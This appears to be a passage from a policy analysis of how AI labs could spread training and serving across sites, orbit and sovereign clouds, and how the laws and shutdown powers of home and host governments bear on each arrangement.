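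In the example, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, so a 27-minute exchange would leave the chips idle for about a quarter of the time. The lab could reduce this by sending data while the chips keep working. But each site's copy of the model drifts from the others between exchanges, and averaging very different copies can produce a worse model. The DiLoCo models had no more than 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents, but that model was still far smaller than the leading ones.

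Large companies have mostly chosen faster connections between sites. Microsoft announced in 2025 that a dedicated fibre network would join its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models together. This helps when one place is short of power, but both sites are in the United States.

The benefit of spreading a training run across sites depends on whether the run can continue after losing one. Suppose a lab divides a 100-day run equally among four countries, and one of them cuts the power on day 50. If the other three sites can continue at three quarters of the original speed, the remaining work takes about 67 days instead of 50, a delay of 17 days. If the software cannot continue without the missing site, any one of the four countries can stop the whole run.

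Spreading training across countries to avoid a shutdown makes the model harder to keep secret. Under a method like DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the weights, so sites in four countries give four governments a chance to steal the model instead of one. Regulators can also treat a network of data centres as a single site, as Sanders's bill would. The November export rule adds together linked data centres that share their work.

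### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and no local government can refuse a permit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The same month, Google announced plans to test its own chips on two satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites.

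Running a large lab in orbit would take a huge amount of equipment. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. If panels turn a quarter of it into electricity, one gigawatt needs about three square kilometres of them. The satellites must also radiate away their heat, since there is no air or water to carry it off. A two-sided radiator near room temperature sheds about 800 watts per square metre, so one gigawatt needs more than a square kilometre of radiators. A company could divide this equipment among thousands of satellites, but they would then need very fast links to train a model together. Google's researchers thought that launch costs might fall far enough by the mid-2030s for the energy costs to compete with those on the ground.

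Moving its computing to orbit would free a lab from local zoning boards and electricity companies, but not from national governments. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. An American lab would need American licences for the launch and the radio frequencies. To launch from another country, it would first need to export the chips.

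An American satellite is mainly under US jurisdiction, so a lab that put its chips on one would lose the protection of a second government that might disagree with the US government. The lab also could not easily bring the chips down and move them elsewhere.

### How small can a training site be?

A lab could try to do without a huge site instead of making one easier to move. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

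By a rough calculation, a lab needs little hardware to do 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the work takes 10¹¹ chip-seconds. A hundred days have 8.64 million seconds, so the lab needs about 11,600 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 17 megawatts.

The speed is realistic for recent Nvidia chips, which have a peak speed a little over twice as high but never sustain it for a whole run. The power figure is slightly low, since the densest servers use closer to two kilowatts per chip. Other reasonable assumptions give a larger site, though still a modest one.

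| Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.5 kW, 100 days | 11,600 | 17 MW |
| The same, with 2 kW per chip | 11,600 | 23 MW |
| H100s at 40% of their peak, 1.4 kW, 100 days | 28,900 | 41 MW |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.5 kW, 30 days | 38,600 | 58 MW |

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly already been looking for sites of about this size, 20 to 30 megawatts, to meet current demand while their gigawatt projects are under construction (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). At Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt, a 17-megawatt site would cost about $660 million, including chips. Anthropic could find a building of that size in dozens of countries.

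A 17-megawatt site would be too small to fall under New York's permit pause or Texas's standards for new connections. Sanders's bill would probably still cover it, but officials would have to know what the tenant was doing, and a building of that size looks much like any other data centre from above.

The run would also be hard to stop with export controls, because it needs about 29,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Denying sites to a determined lab will probably not prevent it from training a single good model.

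### Why the labs still want gigawatts

A finished training run is a small part of what a lab does with its chips. The run in the example takes about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, it would cost $111 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

Much of the rest goes to research. Before a lab commits to a final run, it tests ideas on smaller models, abandons runs that go wrong and generates training data with older models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of its released models. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic can train a model with relatively few operations partly because it has already used many more to work out how to do so.

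A lab forced into a small site could still use what it had learned, and its next model might be excellent. But after that, it would test new ideas more slowly than its competitors. Its competitors could also use any efficient method that became public on much larger clusters.

Serving customers needs even more hardware. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for every token, or fragment of text, it processes. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to process a quadrillion tokens, twice as many as the training run. Google reported in 2025 that it was processing more than a quadrillion tokens a month. A lab with that much traffic and a model of this size would need about 77,000 chips and 116 megawatts even if the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training. The real figures could be several times higher, because chips generating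 text one token at a time are usually less efficient and sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

Serving customers is much easier to spread across sites than training is. A lab could use a hundred sites of 25 megawatts each, and any one local government could then threaten only 1% of its capacity. The lab would have to deal with a hundred landlords and electricity companies, as the Bitcoin miners who left China did on a smaller scale. Together the sites would still draw 2.5 gigawatts and hold more than a million chips, so the lab would still depend on whoever controlled the chip supply.

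A lab could also keep a small site for training and license its weights to cloud providers abroad, which would run the model for their own customers. The lab would need far fewer data centres of its own, but it would have to trust those companies, and the governments that regulate them, with copies of its most valuable asset.

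## What do sovereign clouds change for labs?

When a lab licenses its model to a cloud provider abroad, a government there may want the model to run on a sovereign cloud, not just in a data centre on its soil. A sovereign cloud is designed to keep data, and sometimes operation, under a chosen state's law and control. Governments that want one worry that another government could read their data or cut off the service, and a design that prevents one of these may do little to prevent the other.

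*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A ministry can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty, for example when German law governs a system that only an American company's engineers know how to run.

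### Three designs

The simplest design is an ordinary cloud region in the customer's country, owned and run by a foreign provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google all have regions in Europe and let customers keep their data there.

Labs may depend on such regions to reach European customers. *EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's own service let customers choose only between processing in the United States and processing anywhere. Customers who wanted Claude to run in the EU could get it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude and other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS runs the system that answers requests on Bedrock. A European government that wanted to stop that service would therefore start with Amazon.

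Another design puts a separate local company in charge. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches Independent European Cloud to Meet Sovereignty Requirements* reports that Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, German companies created for the purpose own the infrastructure and employ the staff. Only EU residents working in the EU control daily operations, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* adds that the service can keep running indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Some of its European employees can independently access a copy of the source code.

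Amazon still owns the German companies. In China, by contrast, an outside company operates the AWS cloud, according to cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*. France has encouraged local ownership too. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs one on Microsoft's. SecNumCloud, France's security standard for sensitive cloud services, limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. Amazon's German companies could not meet that rule under their present ownership.

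OpenAI partnered with the German software company SAP on OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service announced in September 2025 and planned for launch in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service on Microsoft's technology, so German officials using it would rely on both a German operator and two American suppliers, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The most isolated design is a disconnected system on the customer's own premises. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could run Azure Local, its on-site cloud, and large AI models with no connection to the public cloud. The models are available only to "qualified" customers, according to Channel Dive. Google has offered its Gemini models on a disconnected version of its cloud since 2025.

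| | Foreign provider's local region | Separate local company | Disconnected system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Provider or its landlord | Local company or its landlord | Customer |
| Staff | Provider's employees, some perhaps abroad | Local employees | Customer's staff or approved contractors |
| Encryption keys | Provider, or customer if it chooses | Local company, or customer if it chooses | Customer |
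| Software updates | Provider writes and installs them | Foreign supplier writes most; local staff install them | Foreign supplier writes them; customer installs them |
| Weights | On the provider's servers | On the local company's servers | On the customer's servers, perhaps encrypted |
| Who can switch it off quickly | Provider, its home state, host state | Local company, host state, perhaps a foreign owner | Customer, host state |

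The table shows typical arrangements, but contracts vary. Under all three designs, the host state can still cut the grid supply if its own law allows it.

### On the premises but still connected

A customer can house the machines in its own building without controlling them. On 2 December 2026 Amazon began offering Claude through AWS AI Factories, which are AWS systems in customers' data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) says that the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to the service.

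Prompts and answers stay inside the customer's building, and Amazon says its hardware prevents both Amazon staff and Anthropic from reading them. The customer and AWS can also agree on the nationality and security clearance of the people who run the system. But *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that neither Amazon nor Anthropic describes a way to run it without an outside connection. The suppliers also decide which models each country gets. Customers can use Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but access to the Fable models depends on the country.

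This reverses the usual hold-up problem, because the customer provides the building and electricity, while the American companies provide the parts that are easiest to withhold. A bank that has prepared a hall for Amazon's equipment may have to accept worse terms when its contract ends, because another supplier would need time to replace the machines.

### What American law can still reach

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply there. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal order.

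A provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act sets out a procedure for this only if the other country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, the provider must rely on the courts' older practice of weighing the two countries' interests.

In June 2025, during a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft would resist an unfounded request but would have to obey a valid one.

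Other American providers would presumably have had to give the same answer. AWS says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. This suggests that such disclosures are rare, although the figure is the company's own and a future administration need not show the same restraint. AWS also points out that the CLOUD Act covers any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States. The Act may therefore apply to a European cloud company with an American branch.

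Encryption can make an order to hand over data useless, because a provider cannot supply readable data if only the customer has the key. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a model has to process a prompt in readable form. Providers therefore isolate the computer while it is working, so that their own engineers cannot look inside. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro system, which does this, and confirmed that it gives AWS staff no means of access. Cornelißen found no independent check of the newer protection in AI Factories.

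Sovereign clouds don't stop the US government from ordering a company to end a service. The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, but export controls and sanctions can prohibit the service itself. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

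In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations. It also said it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. Amazon's copy of its source code serves a similar purpose. According to Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?*, Amazon promises that the service is more or less impossible to discontinue.

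That promise depends partly on German company law. In the kind of company Amazon created, managing directors normally have to follow the owner's instructions, and the owner can dismiss them. They can refuse an instruction that would break the law, and AWS says they must act in the German company's interests. If the US government ordered Amazon to close the service, the directors might refuse and ask a German court to support them. Amazon could then break American law without choosing to.

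The German staff might keep the service running for months, but it would slowly deteriorate. They would have to fix every new security flaw themselves and could not easily buy new American chips. Having the source code would not entitle them to any lab's next model. A separate local company therefore makes a shutdown gradual instead of sudden, which gives a government time to find a replacement.

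### Who operates the data centres outside America

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to measure how often a local data centre has a foreign operator. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand and recorded the companies and governments involved. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

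US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment value because they included many of the largest ones. Among projects with a reported AI use, US companies operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the value. The study could confirm domestic operators outside China for only 11% of the total value. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American designs.

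The study lists no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, perhaps often because their developers had not chosen one yet. American companies' share would stay at 48% if they ran none of these projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53%, but this appears to count Chinese companies' projects inside China as foreign. Without those, it is about 49%.

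The figures are rough for other reasons too. The researchers used money as a stand-in for computing power, although building costs differ between countries. China discloses little about its projects. The standard search question asked about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies, so it may have turned up more American involvement than a random sample would. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Amazon's German service opened or the UAE announced its campus.

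Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim authority over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with a third-party estimate that 54% of it is in the United States, then add 48% of the remainder. Applying the same method to Epoch AI's newer estimate for AI computing gives a higher figure. That estimate puts 72% in the United States and 18% outside the United States and China. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the US government has some claim over about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity.

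A legal claim is weaker than control, as the study acknowledges. But the results show that a country can host a great deal of computing and still depend on a foreign company to run it.

### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This alarmed European and Canadian leaders, who worried that American rules could arbitrarily cut off projects that relied on the models (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). On 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Austria had urged the EU to explore hosting the company.

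Austria's idea would have helped only if Anthropic had, in addition to servers in Europe, a European legal home, European staff and a sufficient supply of chips that the US government could not withhold. Even then, American export rules might have covered a model developed in San Francisco.

*Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) described the shutdown as an investment risk for Canadian provinces hoping to attract data centres. A province might approve a site and reserve electricity for it, only for an order from Washington to stop the models running there. The site could run other models, but the province would not have chosen that.

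The reaction may have given labs some protection. If a restriction angers a dozen friendly governments, officials in Washington have another reason to keep it short. The June controls lasted 18 days, but there is no clear evidence that foreign complaints shortened them.

European law has so far addressed data and competition more than the risk of a foreign shutdown. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take reasonable steps against foreign government access to non-personal data where that access would conflict with European law. The Act also makes it easier to switch providers, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. Switching helps if another company offers the same model or a good substitute, but it cannot restore access to a model that the lab has withdrawn everywhere.

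EU governments have found it harder to agree on excluding American providers. They argued for years over whether a planned European security certificate should require the most trusted clouds to be immune from foreign law. France wanted a strict rule, while several other countries worried about higher costs and fewer choices. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases. It scores services on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, exposure to foreign law and supply chains.

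The Commission has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act since April 2025. Its aims include at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and helping public bodies buy secure European cloud services for sensitive work. The act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments, and it could not create the chips or models that Europe now buys from America.

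Rules on public purchasing could matter more to a lab than rules on data centres. If European governments bought only from operators with no American owners, OpenAI could still sell through a company such as Delos, but Amazon's German service might lose government contracts. The EU's AI Act would apply in either case, because it covers models supplied to European customers from anywhere in the world.

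### What labs gain and what they take on

Sovereign services let labs sell to customers who could not use their models before. Many banks, ministries and hospitals have to keep certain data in their own country or building. Amazon names Akbank in Turkey, and Petrobras and the legal technology company Forlex in Brazil, as organisations interested in running Claude on their premises. Revenue from such customers would make a lab slightly less dependent on American ones.

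However, the customer may have a closer relationship with the cloud provider than with the lab. AWS (2025) advertises AI Factories as a way to get leading models without negotiating a separate contract with each developer. If Amazon and Anthropic fell out, Amazon would still have the customer relationship and the equipment and staff on site, so it could offer the customer a different model.

Sovereign services also make it harder for a lab to move the work of answering requests, which is otherwise its easiest work to move. A lab can normally send a request to whichever data centre has spare chips, but a sovereign contract forbids this. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, requests to Google's Gemma 4 models stay in Brandenburg, according to 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*. If the Brandenburg site fails, the provider can't use idle chips in Ireland to answer them.

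The provider also has to set aside machines, and sometimes staff, for a limited group of customers. An AI Factory's computing serves only the customer or a group the customer chooses. A lab cannot use those chips for a training run during a shortage. The lab may also have to support an old version of a model for years because a ministry has approved only that version.

These commitments are still small compared with the labs' main operations. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 chips for AI. At two kilowatts each, the chips would draw eight megawatts, less than 1% of the power of a one-gigawatt campus. Renting them at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $35 million a quarter, or 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

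Amazon's German project is larger, with a planned investment of €7.8 billion. If Amazon spent all of that on AI data centres, it could buy roughly a quarter of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's average cost, but most of the cloud's services have nothing to do with AI. A lab expelled from the United States could not continue its research on sovereign clouds like these. A host government that closed one would also hurt the lab much less than a government that closed a main training campus.

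Labs can reduce their exposure by supplying only models they have already released as open-weight, which anyone can download and run. The Gemma 4 models that Amazon added to its German service in September 2026 are open-weight. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* reports that Amazon also planned to add its own Nova 2 Lite, along with open-weight models from OpenAI and the French lab Mistral. A government can keep using an open-weight model whatever happens to its developer. But labs usually keep their best models closed, so a customer who wants the best has to accept some dependence on the lab.

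### A copy the lab cannot recall

A disconnected system solves the customer's problem by taking control away from the lab. If a lab puts its model on machines with no outside connection, it can't withdraw the model or see how people use it. Anthropic is already in this position with the US military's copies of Claude. A sovereign customer abroad could put any lab in the same position, and an American court would be less likely to help the lab.

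The lab could still ban certain uses in the contract. But without usage records, it could show that a police force had broken the ban only if the customer let inspectors in or an employee spoke out. If researchers found a way to make the model help design a weapon, the lab could correct the version on its own servers within hours, but it could only send the correction to the disconnected customer and rely on someone there to install it.

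Even a connected sovereign service can make misuse harder to detect, because the isolation that stops foreign spies from reading prompts also keeps out the lab's safety team. Software inside the isolated system can check prompts automatically, but somebody has to decide what to do when it finds a problem. According to 최, the European Sovereign Cloud retains nothing from AI requests by default, but some models may keep limited data to detect abuse.

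Running a model in a customer's building also risks theft of the weights. A government with the machine on its premises can have very good engineers examine it for as long as it likes. Encryption tied to the chip makes copying the weights harder, but a determined state with physical access might eventually succeed. Amazon says AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set for running Claude in customers' buildings. Neither company says that a customer can own the weights or take them elsewhere.

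A lab could design a disconnected model to stop working unless someone renewed its licence every few months. The lab could then cut off a customer who misused the model, but the US government could also order the lab not to renew. Washington could therefore still switch off the customer's isolated system, though only once the current licence expired. The central difficulty with sovereign AI from American labs is that the US government can also use any control a lab keeps for safety.

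One compromise would be to divide the power to renew among the lab, the customer's government and an independent body in another country, with any two able to approve. If the US government stopped the lab from renewing, the other two could keep the model running. If the customer misused the model, the lab and the independent body could refuse to renew. The arrangement would depend on the independent body, which might face pressure from both sides. The US government could also forbid the export in the first place.

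Once the weights are on a disconnected machine, the American government can punish the lab but cannot stop the model from running. Officials who worry about losing control would therefore act before delivery, by requiring a licence or limiting which models the lab may deliver. As a result, labs' home government would probably become more involved in each sale.

The lab regains some leverage over time, because AI models improve so quickly that a customer's copy may be well behind the newest ones within a year. A customer that wants the next version has to stay on good terms with the lab, much as a host country that wants new chips has to stay on good terms with the US government. The lab has less leverage if the old model is already good enough for the customer's purposes. A government that uses AI to read its citizens' messages, for example, may not need the latest version.

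### A lab's position with each government

| Design | Home government | Host government | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign provider's local region | Can order the lab or provider to stop at once | Can close the site or restrict sales | Withdraw the model and, unless isolation prevents it, monitor use |
| Separate local company | Can stop new models, updates and chips; can order a US parent to act | Can give orders directly to the local company | Enforce its contract, if the company and local courts cooperate |
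| Disconnected system | Can block delivery, but can't easily stop an installed copy | Can keep the copy running or seize it | Withhold later versions |

Further down the table, the host government has more power and the home government has less, but the lab gains little. A foreign host might object to an American order that the lab also dislikes, which would help the lab in a dispute like the one in June. But the host would also control machines that the lab could no longer reach, and it might plan to use them in ways the lab dislikes even more.

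Hosts have a reason to be careful, because a government that shuts down a sovereign cloud loses tax revenue and may also disable its own ministries and hospitals. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shutdown would cost the lab $1 billion and the government $3 billion. Under the even split used earlier, the government would pay the lab $1 billion to keep the service going. A state can therefore weaken its bargaining position by relying on the system it hosts.

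The hardest case for a lab would be contradictory orders. Washington might tell it to end a service while a European government ordered the local operator to continue because hospitals depended on it. In an ordinary cloud region, the lab would probably obey Washington, because most of its staff and computing are in the United States. If a local partner ran the service, the lab could stop sending updates and truthfully say it could do nothing more. Some labs may come to value that excuse, though American officials would probably ask why the lab had signed a contract that left it unable to end the service.
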